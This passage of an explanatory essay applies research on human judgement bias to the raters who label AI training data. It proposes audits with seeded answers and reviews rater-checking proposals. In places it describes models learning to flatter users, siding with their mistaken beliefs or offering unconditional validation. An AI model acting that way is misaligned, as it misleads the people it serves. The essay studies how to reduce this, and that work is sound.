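The remedy is called sequential unmasking. An examiner first analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. Information about the rest of the case comes later or not at all, and the examiner has to document any change of mind. This removes the opportunity for bias, at least in the part of the judgement already recorded, so examiners don't have to resist it there.

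A version for raters would have them answer the question themselves, or list the facts a correct answer must contain, before they see the model's answer. In related work on AI advice, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the interface made them decide first, wait, or ask for the recommendation. Participants liked these designs less than ones that simply showed the recommendation with an explanation. Fewer wrong acceptances could mean better discrimination or a stricter criterion, and the participants had no particular wish for the AI to be right.

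Sequential unmasking can keep an examiner from favouring a result by hiding whom the police suspect, but it cannot remove the beliefs that raters already hold. Recording an answer first could even commit a rater to a mistaken view and make a correction less welcome. The procedure is more promising when a rater's stake in the answer comes from outside, such as from knowing what the user hopes to hear.

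### Instructions and warnings

Changing the instructions given to witnesses can reduce mistaken identifications in police line-ups. In 1981 Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later asked them to pick out the culprit. When the culprit was absent from the line-up, 78% of the witnesses whose instructions implied that the culprit was present chose somebody, compared with 33% of those told that the culprit might not be there. Later reviews of similar experiments found that neutral instructions can also reduce correct identifications, which suggests that witnesses adopt a stricter criterion. These instructions address a bias that combines an expectation that the culprit is present with pressure to choose.

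Raters face similar pressure when the interface makes them pick the better of two answers. A developer could tell them that both may be wrong and add a button for marking both as wrong. This would probably make raters more cautious about accepting any answer, pleasing or not.

Considering the opposite targets people's own views more directly. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in 1984 on supporters and opponents of capital punishment, who read two studies with conflicting results and rated the quality of each. Telling some of them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had found the opposite result, and they judged the two studies much more evenly. The ratings had no answer key, so we can't tell whether the procedure improved sensitivity or only moved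 the criteria. The experiment also didn't separate desire from prior belief, which is a problem in headline studies too.

This is still the most promising instruction for raters, because it is designed to close the gap between their criteria for pleasing and unwelcome answers. A rater would ask, "Would I accept this evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion?" The question should lower the bar for unwelcome answers and raise it for pleasing ones. Answering it takes time, and raters who see it hundreds of times may stop thinking about it.

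General warnings have worked less well. In the pooled misinformation experiments, teaching people about their own biases had no significant effect on discrimination or on the criterion. A warning can only work if people notice when their criterion has moved, and in Reckless and colleagues' experiment, participants' descriptions of their strategy bore little relation to how their criterion had moved.

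### Training that makes people suspicious

The most popular training against misinformation is inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques to help them recognise those techniques later. Two large analyses measured its effects on discrimination and on the criterion separately, and their results disagree. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* found that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination and made people more likely to call any item false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general.

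The choice of headlines may explain some of the conflict. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains how a general rise in suspicion can look like an improvement. If the false headlines look believable at first and the true ones already look doubtful, ratings of the false headlines can drop further.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found a similar problem in one of the most favourable results. In the game, players pose as spreaders of misinformation and learn six of their techniques. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had reported that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone had seen the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, which may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of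 them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed, and the evidence for no change was about ten to one for discrimination and five to one for bias. But each test had only two true headlines, so it measured each person's discrimination very roughly.

Adding practice with feedback may reduce the side effect. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which people who only played the game became more suspicious of all news by 0.35 standard deviations and did not improve their discrimination. Those who also did feedback exercises became more suspicious by 0.16, and their discrimination improved very slightly, by 0.06.

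The dispute over discrimination matters less to a developer than it might seem, because even on the favourable reading, we can't tell from an unchanged overall criterion whether people now treat congenial and uncongenial claims more evenly. A course on spotting bad AI answers could make raters reject more unwelcome corrections without reducing the difference in how they treat the two, so it needs testing on both welcome and unwelcome answers.

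### An audit of raters

A developer can measure the gap between a rater's thresholds for pleasing and unwelcome answers by mixing answers of known correctness into the ordinary work. The audit needs equal numbers of four kinds of answer: pleasing and correct, pleasing and incorrect, unwelcome and correct, and unwelcome and incorrect. Each rater judges whether each answer is correct. The developer then calculates d' and c from the hit and false alarm rates, separately for pleasing and unwelcome answers.

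Finding out what pleases each rater is difficult. Researchers can ask raters for their views on many factual questions some weeks in advance, mixed in with other topics, and then write answers that agree or disagree with those views. This measures the bias that affects real labels, but it doesn't separate what raters want to be true from what they expect to be true. Researchers can instead assign the stakes at random, as in the proposed design for written claims, by paying a bonus if a particular answer turns out to be correct. This isolates the wish, but a small bonus may produce a weaker wish than a rater's own convictions do. With either method, the correct and incorrect answers should have similar length, tone and confidence, because assertive wording alone can move the criterion.

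How many answers does this take? When a proportion p comes from n judgements, the variance of z(p) is approximately

p(1 − p) / (n × φ²)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z(p). For a rater with a d' of 1 and criteria close to zero, this averages about 1.74/n. The criterion is half the sum of two such values with the sign reversed, so its variance is 0.87/n, and the difference between two criteria has a variance of 1.74/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the shift must be 2.8 times its standard error. For a shift of 0.3, that gives

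n = 2.8² × 1.74 / 0.3² ≈ 150

answers of each of the four kinds, or about 600 in total. The same reasoning gives the other figures in this table, where the last two rows assume that raters' true shifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| What the audit should detect | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A shift of 0.3 in one rater's criterion | 600 answers |
| A difference of 0.3 in one rater's d' | 2,400 answers |
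| A bonus of 0.3 in one rater's pairwise choices | 340 pairs |
| An average shift of 0.3 in a group, with 80 answers each | 18 raters |
| A procedure that reduces the average shift from 0.3 to zero, with 80 answers each | 32 raters with the procedure and 32 without |

A short test can therefore measure a group's shift, but measuring one rater's shift takes many more answers from that rater. With 80 answers, the standard error of one rater's shift is about 0.29, so roughly half of the apparent variation between raters would be noise. A developer who dismissed the raters with the largest shifts after 80 answers would often dismiss the wrong people. Collecting 600 answers from each rater over several weeks would give usable estimates if raters' shifts are as stable as those Layher and colleagues measured. Even then, about five in 100 raters with no shift would appear to have one.

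The pairwise version needs fewer judgements and resembles the task that produces most training data. The pleasing answer is correct in half of the pairs and incorrect in the other half, and the formulas for pairwise choices then give d' and the bonus. But pairwise choices can't show whether a rater has become stricter or more lenient about every answer, so a thorough audit would also include some single answers.

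Seeded answers can change the rater behavior they are meant to measure. If half of them are wrong and they make up a large part of the work, raters will learn to expect more errors than the model makes. Limiting them to one task in ten would reduce this effect, but each individual estimate would then require 6,000 tasks. Adding neutral answers would make the audit 50% longer, but would show whether raters are too generous to pleasing answers, too harsh on unwelcome ones, or both.

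The last row of the table may be the most useful to a developer. With 64 raters and about 5,000 judgements, a company could test whether considering the opposite, or any other procedure, eliminates the gap on its own material. It would need around four times as many raters to detect a procedure that halves the gap.

### Changing who judges what

Some changes to how developers collect feedback could help without retraining the raters. The simplest is to ask two questions, "Is this answer correct?" and "Which answer do you prefer?", and to store the replies separately. This separates accuracy from qualities such as warmth and speed, which a single thumbs-up combines. Gawronski and colleagues' accuracy-first experiment suggests that this would help a little and that the answers to the first question would still be biased. However, developers can check those answers against a key and correct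 them, which they cannot do with preferences.

A second change is to have people who did not write the prompt judge whether the answer is correct. This helps only to the extent that their beliefs differ from the user's. They may favor the same answer as the user when a misconception is widespread, or when the question is political and the raters are like-minded.

There is also a good argument for keeping users involved. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences. An outsider cannot tell whether an explanation was too technical for the person who asked. The two positions are compatible if users judge how helpful an answer was and other people judge whether it was true.

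Developers could also hide the user's stance from the people who check correctness. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure antibiotics will clear up my cold, so how many should I take?" The checker would see only the question of whether antibiotics cure colds and the model's factual claims about it. Developers would have to remove opening phrases such as "You're right that", which reveal the stance. Hiding the stance removes the temptation to side with the user out of politeness or sympathy, but it doesn't correct a checker who also believes that antibiotics cure colds. Somebody must still read the full exchange to judge whether the correction was tactful and whether the model answered what the user needed to know.

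Using independent checkers and hiding the stance therefore address different causes, and a developer could combine them. Both act before the labels reach the reward model, so they avoid the difficulty of penalizing flattery without also penalizing deserved agreement. They cost more, because each answer needs at least two people. To reduce the cost, the developer could reserve the extra check for pairs where the user states a belief and the two responses disagree about it. These were 13% to 20% of the pairs in the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

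### Proposals that await results

Several schemes for checking human judges, including Langer and colleagues' framework for human oversight, exist only as proposals. Another of these is designed for debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. The judge would rate every claim as true or false and state their confidence, so that researchers could compute d' for each judge and see how well confidence tracks accuracy. A third model would flag arguments likely to exploit known human biases. It is not yet known whether a model can do that reliably in long arguments, and a flag that made judges suspicious of every claim would repeat the failure of some misinformation training.

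*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and changing the order of the answers, then discarding or discounting inconsistent responses. As initial evidence of inconsistency, it reports that in the PRISM dataset, ratings for about 20% of closely similar pairs of prompts differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Such checks can find careless raters and people with no real opinion, but they would miss a rater whose preference for pleasing answers biases every verdict in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for raters who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way.

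The most detailed recent proposal is Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit for what they call rater state, meaning a rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion while working. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that models then learn this style. The audit would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. It would collect at least five responses to each prompt and count features such as validating phrases and how soon they appear. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be concentrated in responses to distressed users, whereas a model trained merely to be warm should show them in responses to all kinds of prompts.

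The planned pilot compares three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of its training. It has no results yet, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that a positive result would validate their measurements but would not show that strained raters were the cause. The audit examines what models write, not raters. Testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, would require records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

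A developer could use seeded answers to test part of the idea sooner, by comparing each rater's criteria for pleasing and unwelcome answers at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of disturbing prompts. The direction of the effect is hard to guess. In Globig and colleagues' factory game, people who expected a stressful speech lost their bias towards the welcome conclusion, so strain might make raters like comforting responses more but believe good news less readily.
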